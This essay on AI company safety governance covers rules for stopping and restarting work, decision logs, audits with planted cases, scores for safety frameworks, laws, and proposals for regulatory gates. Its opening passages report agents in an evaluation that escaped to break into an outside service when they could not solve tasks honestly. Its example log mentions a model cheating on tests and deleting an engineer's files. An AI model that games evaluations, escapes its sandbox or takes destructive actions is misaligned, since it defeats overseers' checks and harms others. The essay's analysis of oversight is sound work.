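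The conditions for restarting should cover the cause of the break-in as well as the security gap that allowed it. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Closing the network route without removing or repairing those tasks leaves that cause in place. Anthropic now asks its partners, before they run a task, to confirm that it is solvable and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

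Under a US offshore drilling rule in place since 2013, anyone may stop the work, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the rig may decide that the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing. This separates the decision to stop from the decision to restart, but the person who approves the restart may also be responsible for getting the well finished. An AI company can do better by choosing an approver whose bonus doesn't depend on the project.

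Good faith has to mean that the employee had a reason and recorded it, even if she turned out to be wrong. With the numbers above, a company that punished every needless stop would punish 95% of the people who followed its rule. Staff will judge the promise by what happens to their colleagues. In October, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had helped to investigate the break-in. Whatever the grounds, the dismissals may have made such a promise harder to believe there.

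Under this rule, the tester could stop her own test for a day if the model switched off a log, but the rule wouldn't give her power over the launch. Stopping the test would alert a manager outside the product team to the incident several weeks before anyone was arguing about the launch date.

### Restraint, or a reaction to public harm?

AI companies' decisions in 2026 may show that they can act against their commercial interests. OpenAI slowed Astra on preliminary evidence, put its largest run on hold for more than five weeks and reportedly shelved a finished model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay. Anthropic gave up a month of changes to its training environments in the spring and postponed its next pretraining run to January. It attributed neither decision to an incident.

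The less flattering reading is that companies act only after the public has seen the harm. OpenAI had signs of trouble for about eight weeks before it stopped the agents, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Even the decision on Astra came 18 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the incident began a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely.

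The strict version of the second reading is false, because OpenAI withdrew its long-running model and Anthropic discarded three days of training before July. But those stops cost the companies little, and neither held back a product that customers were waiting for. The expensive stops came after the break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for an exception, since the reported trigger was an internal test, but OpenAI shelved it within days of another escape, amid worldwide attention.

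A company that changes course after a public incident may be responding to new evidence of harm rather than to embarrassment. But OpenAI already knew on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service, and it resumed the evaluations two days later. On 20 July it mainly learned that someone else had been hurt.

A costly stop after a quiet year, based on internal evidence alone, would be much stronger proof of restraint. No example from 2026 quite fits, and a company shouldn't count on having the resolve to do this. It can adopt the rule on stopping and restarting in the weeks after an incident, when nobody objects to caution. OpenAI promised such a rule in August. The tester's company has had no incident, so it would have to adopt one without that advantage.

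## Checking whether the arrangement works

The tester's company could adopt gates, triggers, a safety committee and a rule for stopping work, and still launch every model on the day the sales team promised. Nobody can tell from a single launch whether the arrangement works, so a board has to compare many decisions, which it can do only if somebody wrote them down at the time.

A decision log has to record when somebody raised the question, what evidence existed then, how many days remained before the next deadline, who objected, who decided, what the company agreed to give up, what happened, and what people learned later. People should write down the evidence before they know the outcome, because otherwise every bad launch will look foreseeable. An internal auditor or the board's secretary should keep the log, rather than the head of product, who would have to record complaints about himself.

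### Ten decisions

Suppose the company had kept a log for the ten months before the tester's launch.

| Raised | Question and evidence then | Days to deadline | Objector | Decider | Cost accepted | Outcome | Learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Jan | Start pretraining? Six open security faults | 90 | Security engineer | Chief executive | 3 weeks | Delayed | Faults repaired, no theft |
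| 9 Feb | Continue a run? Model cheated on 4 of 200 tests | 60 | Nobody | Head of research | None | Continued | Cheating became rarer |
| 20 Mar | Open the model to staff? 12 odd transcripts | 12 | Tester | Head of product | None | Opened | It deleted an engineer's files |
| 8 Apr | Release an update? Users happy, two of six experts uneasy | 6 | Two experts | Head of product | None | Released | Withdrawn after five days |
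| 14 May | Let the agent use customers' passwords? 3 misuses in 100 tests | 9 | Tester | Head of product | None | Allowed | No harm found |
| 15 Jun | Skip the second round of tests? First round passed | 4 | Tester | Head of product | None | Skipped | A customer found a fault |
| 10 Jul | Stop a test? One unexplained connection | 45 | On-call engineer | Duty manager | 1 day | Stopped for a day | False alarm |
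| 21 Aug | Launch voice calls? No test for fraud | 8 | Policy analyst | Head of product | None | Launched | Nobody has checked |
| 9 Sep | Release a small update? All tests passed | 30 | Nobody | Head of testing | None | Released | No fault found |
| 1 Oct | Let in 40 customers? 2 faults in 5,000 tasks | 10 | Tester | Chief executive | 2 days | Opened after a repair | Repair held |

People objected in eight of the ten cases and changed the result in three. Both objections raised more than 40 days before a deadline succeeded, but only one of the six raised in the last two weeks did, and that one led only to a two-day delay. If timing made no difference, there would still be an 11% chance that both early objections would be among the three successes, so the pattern gives the board a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that timing mattered.

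The head of product rejected all five objections that reached him, and the other deciders accepted all three that reached them. Chance alone would produce a split this clean about once in 56 times. He may be careless, or he may get the late cases, since he never had more than 12 days. The board can't tell from the log which explanation is right, but it could start to find out by sending the next few late cases to someone else.

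Three of his five decisions turned out badly. One did no known harm, and for the fifth, nobody has gone back to look at the voice calls. If "nobody has checked" appears often in the last column, the company will look safer than it is.

Six of the ten questions came up within 12 days of a deadline. Some bunching is normal, because the last approval has to come near the launch. The late question about fraud in the voice calls is more worrying, since the company must have known for months that it was building them and anyone could have asked in the spring. An auditor can look for such cases by comparing the date somebody raised a problem with the date the evidence first appeared in the test records.

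The tester also made four of the eight objections. If she resigns, next year's log may contain fewer objections, and the board could easily conclude, wrongly, that there were fewer problems.

Managers can keep a matter out of the log by settling it in conversation, so the auditor should sample failed tests and check how many led to an entry. The company's lawyers will worry about the log because a court could order the company to hand it over. But dated entries can also help a company. For example, a signed entry from the day Anthropic chose its original pretraining date would have answered Tech Trenches' complaint that outsiders couldn't check the delay.

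### A year without a refusal

A log might instead cover ten launches with no refusals. This record could come from a company that approves everything or from one that tests honestly. The test in the earlier worked example fails 13.5% of models, so a company that used it honestly would have no failures in ten launches 23% of the time, and none in twenty launches 5.5% of the time.

Good product teams make the record even harder to interpret. If they repair or withdraw weak models before the review, perhaps only 2% of the models that reach it will fail, which gives an 82% chance that ten launches in a row will pass. The log should therefore include the models that teams pulled back themselves.

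A rehearsal can show whether staff would know how to stop a release. The auditor announces an invented result, for example that a model due out in four days has failed its trigger, and checks whether the duty manager knows whom to call and whether the sales team can reach customers who already have a trial version. A rehearsal is poor evidence that executives would accept the losses from stopping a real release, because an executive who knows it is an exercise loses nothing by saying no.

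Planted test cases show whether reviewers notice a fault. An auditor takes the records of an old model that misbehaved, changes the name and dates, and submits them as the records of a new model. Airports use the same method. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

Planted cases also give reviewers practice with faults they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

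A perfect score on a few planted cases proves little, because a review that misses 40% of faults will still catch five out of five about 8% of the time. Planted cases are also a poor test of the chief executive, because she knows which models her company is building. Staff may resent being tested this way, so the company should tell them that it plants cases, but not when.

Only real decisions show whether executives will make sacrifices for safety, so someone has to review those decisions later. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well. To limit this bias, a reviewer who took no part in the decisions could read each entry with the last two columns covered and write down what she would have decided before uncovering them.

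The review should include models the company held back, which it can keep testing internally. Otherwise the company will learn about faults only in the models it released. About 70% of the refusals in the worked example concerned safe models, so several needless delays don't necessarily mean the arrangement is failing.

### Grading the published frameworks

Outsiders can't see a company's log, so they mostly judge its published framework. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. It grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

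The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, the graders gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

| Company | Governance | Overall |
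|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 20% | 18% |
| *Best score on each criterion, combined* | 75% | 54% |

The frameworks are especially weak on decision-making. Most leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto, and use phrases like "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. G42, Microsoft and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

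The last row suggests that governance is the easiest part to improve, because a company could reach 75% by copying what its competitors have already written. Google DeepMind could quickly raise its governance score to Anthropic's, adding about 9 points to its overall score, without changing how it makes decisions.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They check whether a company's documents contain a commitment, without assessing its quality or whether the company keeps it. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. The method can also miss strengths. OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general to let its safety committee halt a release, but that agreement is outside its framework, so it would have earned no credit. The study discloses that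 SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came second for governance.

A revised version of the study, which appeared after February 2026, still grades Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the highest score in the table applies to rules that Anthropic has since replaced. The new policy might gain points for outside review and lose some for dropping the commitment to pause.

### What the rules require of a decision

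Several laws now refer to these frameworks, but a law can require a company to publish its procedure without setting many requirements for the procedure itself. The table compares what four sets of rules and the White House Accord specify.

| | Who decides | When | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company chooses, but must describe its internal governance | The company must explain how it reviews risks before a release or extensive internal use | Framework, a report on each new frontier model, serious incidents |
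| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company chooses | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster reporting of incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company chooses | No gate, but audits start in 2028 | Auditors check the company |
| EU Code of Practice | The company must give four kinds of responsibility to suitable people or bodies | It may go ahead only after judging the risk acceptable | Framework and model report go to the EU's AI Office |
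| White House Accord (September 2026) | Provides for a board committee | Sets no gate | An outside auditor |

The closest California's law comes to a rule on timing is its requirement that large developers describe how they review their risk assessments as part of a decision to deploy. The developer chooses the reviewer and the standard. Breaking the published framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes, so the investigation and the publicity would probably deter it more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that how California carries out the law will also matter elsewhere.

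A developer can also limit what the law enforces by writing a separate document to comply with it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive, so California would presumably not enforce the fuller document. In thezvi's view, this shows that a company will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to.

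The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's approach. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's audits should show whether companies followed their written commitments, which neither New York nor California checks as directly. However, an audit usually comes after the decision.

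The EU's Code of Practice is the only one of the five that covers who does what in much detail. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that these arrangements work. The executive in charge of support and monitoring cannot also run the business activities that create the risk. In the tester's company, the head of product could own the risk from his agent, but he couldn't be the executive who monitors how well he manages it. This is close to the separation that Fama and Jensen recommended. It doesn't guarantee real authority, as banks found when the law made them appoint board risk committees, and the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

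The White House Accord also mentions a body inside the company, the board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

### Two proposals for a gate in law

None of these rules lets a government stop a training run before it starts, but Amodei proposed a law that would. The plan in his November 2026 essay has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader limit on the pace of frontier AI development.

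Government agencies, or third parties they license, would do the testing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and a company could not proceed with a model that reached one without matching safeguards. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer instead of only slowing it down.

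Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train. Under an actual licence, the company would have to wait for the agency's approval before training. If the agency can only block training, runs continue until it has gathered enough evidence to act, so a slow or understaffed agency would let most of them through.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. The wait would apply to any significantly more powerful model, with narrow exceptions for safety work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It would start automatically, whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous, so nobody would be under pressure to avoid that finding. A company might still present a large advance as several small ones so that no single model counted as significantly more powerful.

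Some evidence suggests that the loop Amodei wants to slow already exists. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. But the wait might slow the loop only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has adopted, by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

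Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's two results, later days of waiting add less delay than the first ones, so a year's delay would probably require a wait of at least six months. All these figures depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up research. They also measure only delay, but waiting can also be useful because testers may find something in that time.

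In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that no American law could be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the US lead over China, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It suggests limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model.

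OpenAI's proposal sets the timing of decisions but not who makes them. It names no agency, penalty or waiting period, and leaves the final limit to "society". It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining and varies with how a company divides up text and what data it uses. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite almost three years of progress between them, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal.

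### Captured or mistaken regulators

When the law requires an agency's approval, that agency's mistakes affect everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expected the large laboratories, which can afford the lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

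The second complaint gained some support in October, when somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. A limit this high keeps the agency away from minor faults, including the tester's 2%, but a company that drafts the limit on its own regulator will attract suspicion. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether it would override state laws. It also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply to the charge of capture, which is that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas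 people are arguing about AI rules in public.

An honest agency can also be wrong, particularly if the company understands the technology better. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and didn't fully understand the plane's flight control software. That software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency had formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority. Embedded evaluators could give an agency overseeing AI its own source of information if they report to it and not only to the company.

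Agencies can also be too cautious, and when one blocks a model that would have been safe, no accident follows to reveal the mistake. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the risk of counterproductive regulation. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger never appears, such as giving the government a clearer view of automated AI research and more staff who understand it. It also proposes deciding in advance at what point automated research becomes dangerous. If research reached that point, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This approach gives an agency time to learn before it has to block anything, but it might leave the agency without the power to act if the danger came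 quickly.

Congress may have to choose between these approaches in 2027. A Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would give the public a second regulator if the first failed. The Democrats won both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was unclear what they would do about AI and that the states might act first.

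An agency given the power to block training runs could keep the same kind of log as the tester's company, recording its reasons, its delays and the decisions it later reversed. If the agency went three years without blocking a run, Congress, like a board that has never seen a refusal, would not know whether every run had been safe or the agency had been too lenient. Congress could then ask an outside auditor to send the agency a planted case that it should block.
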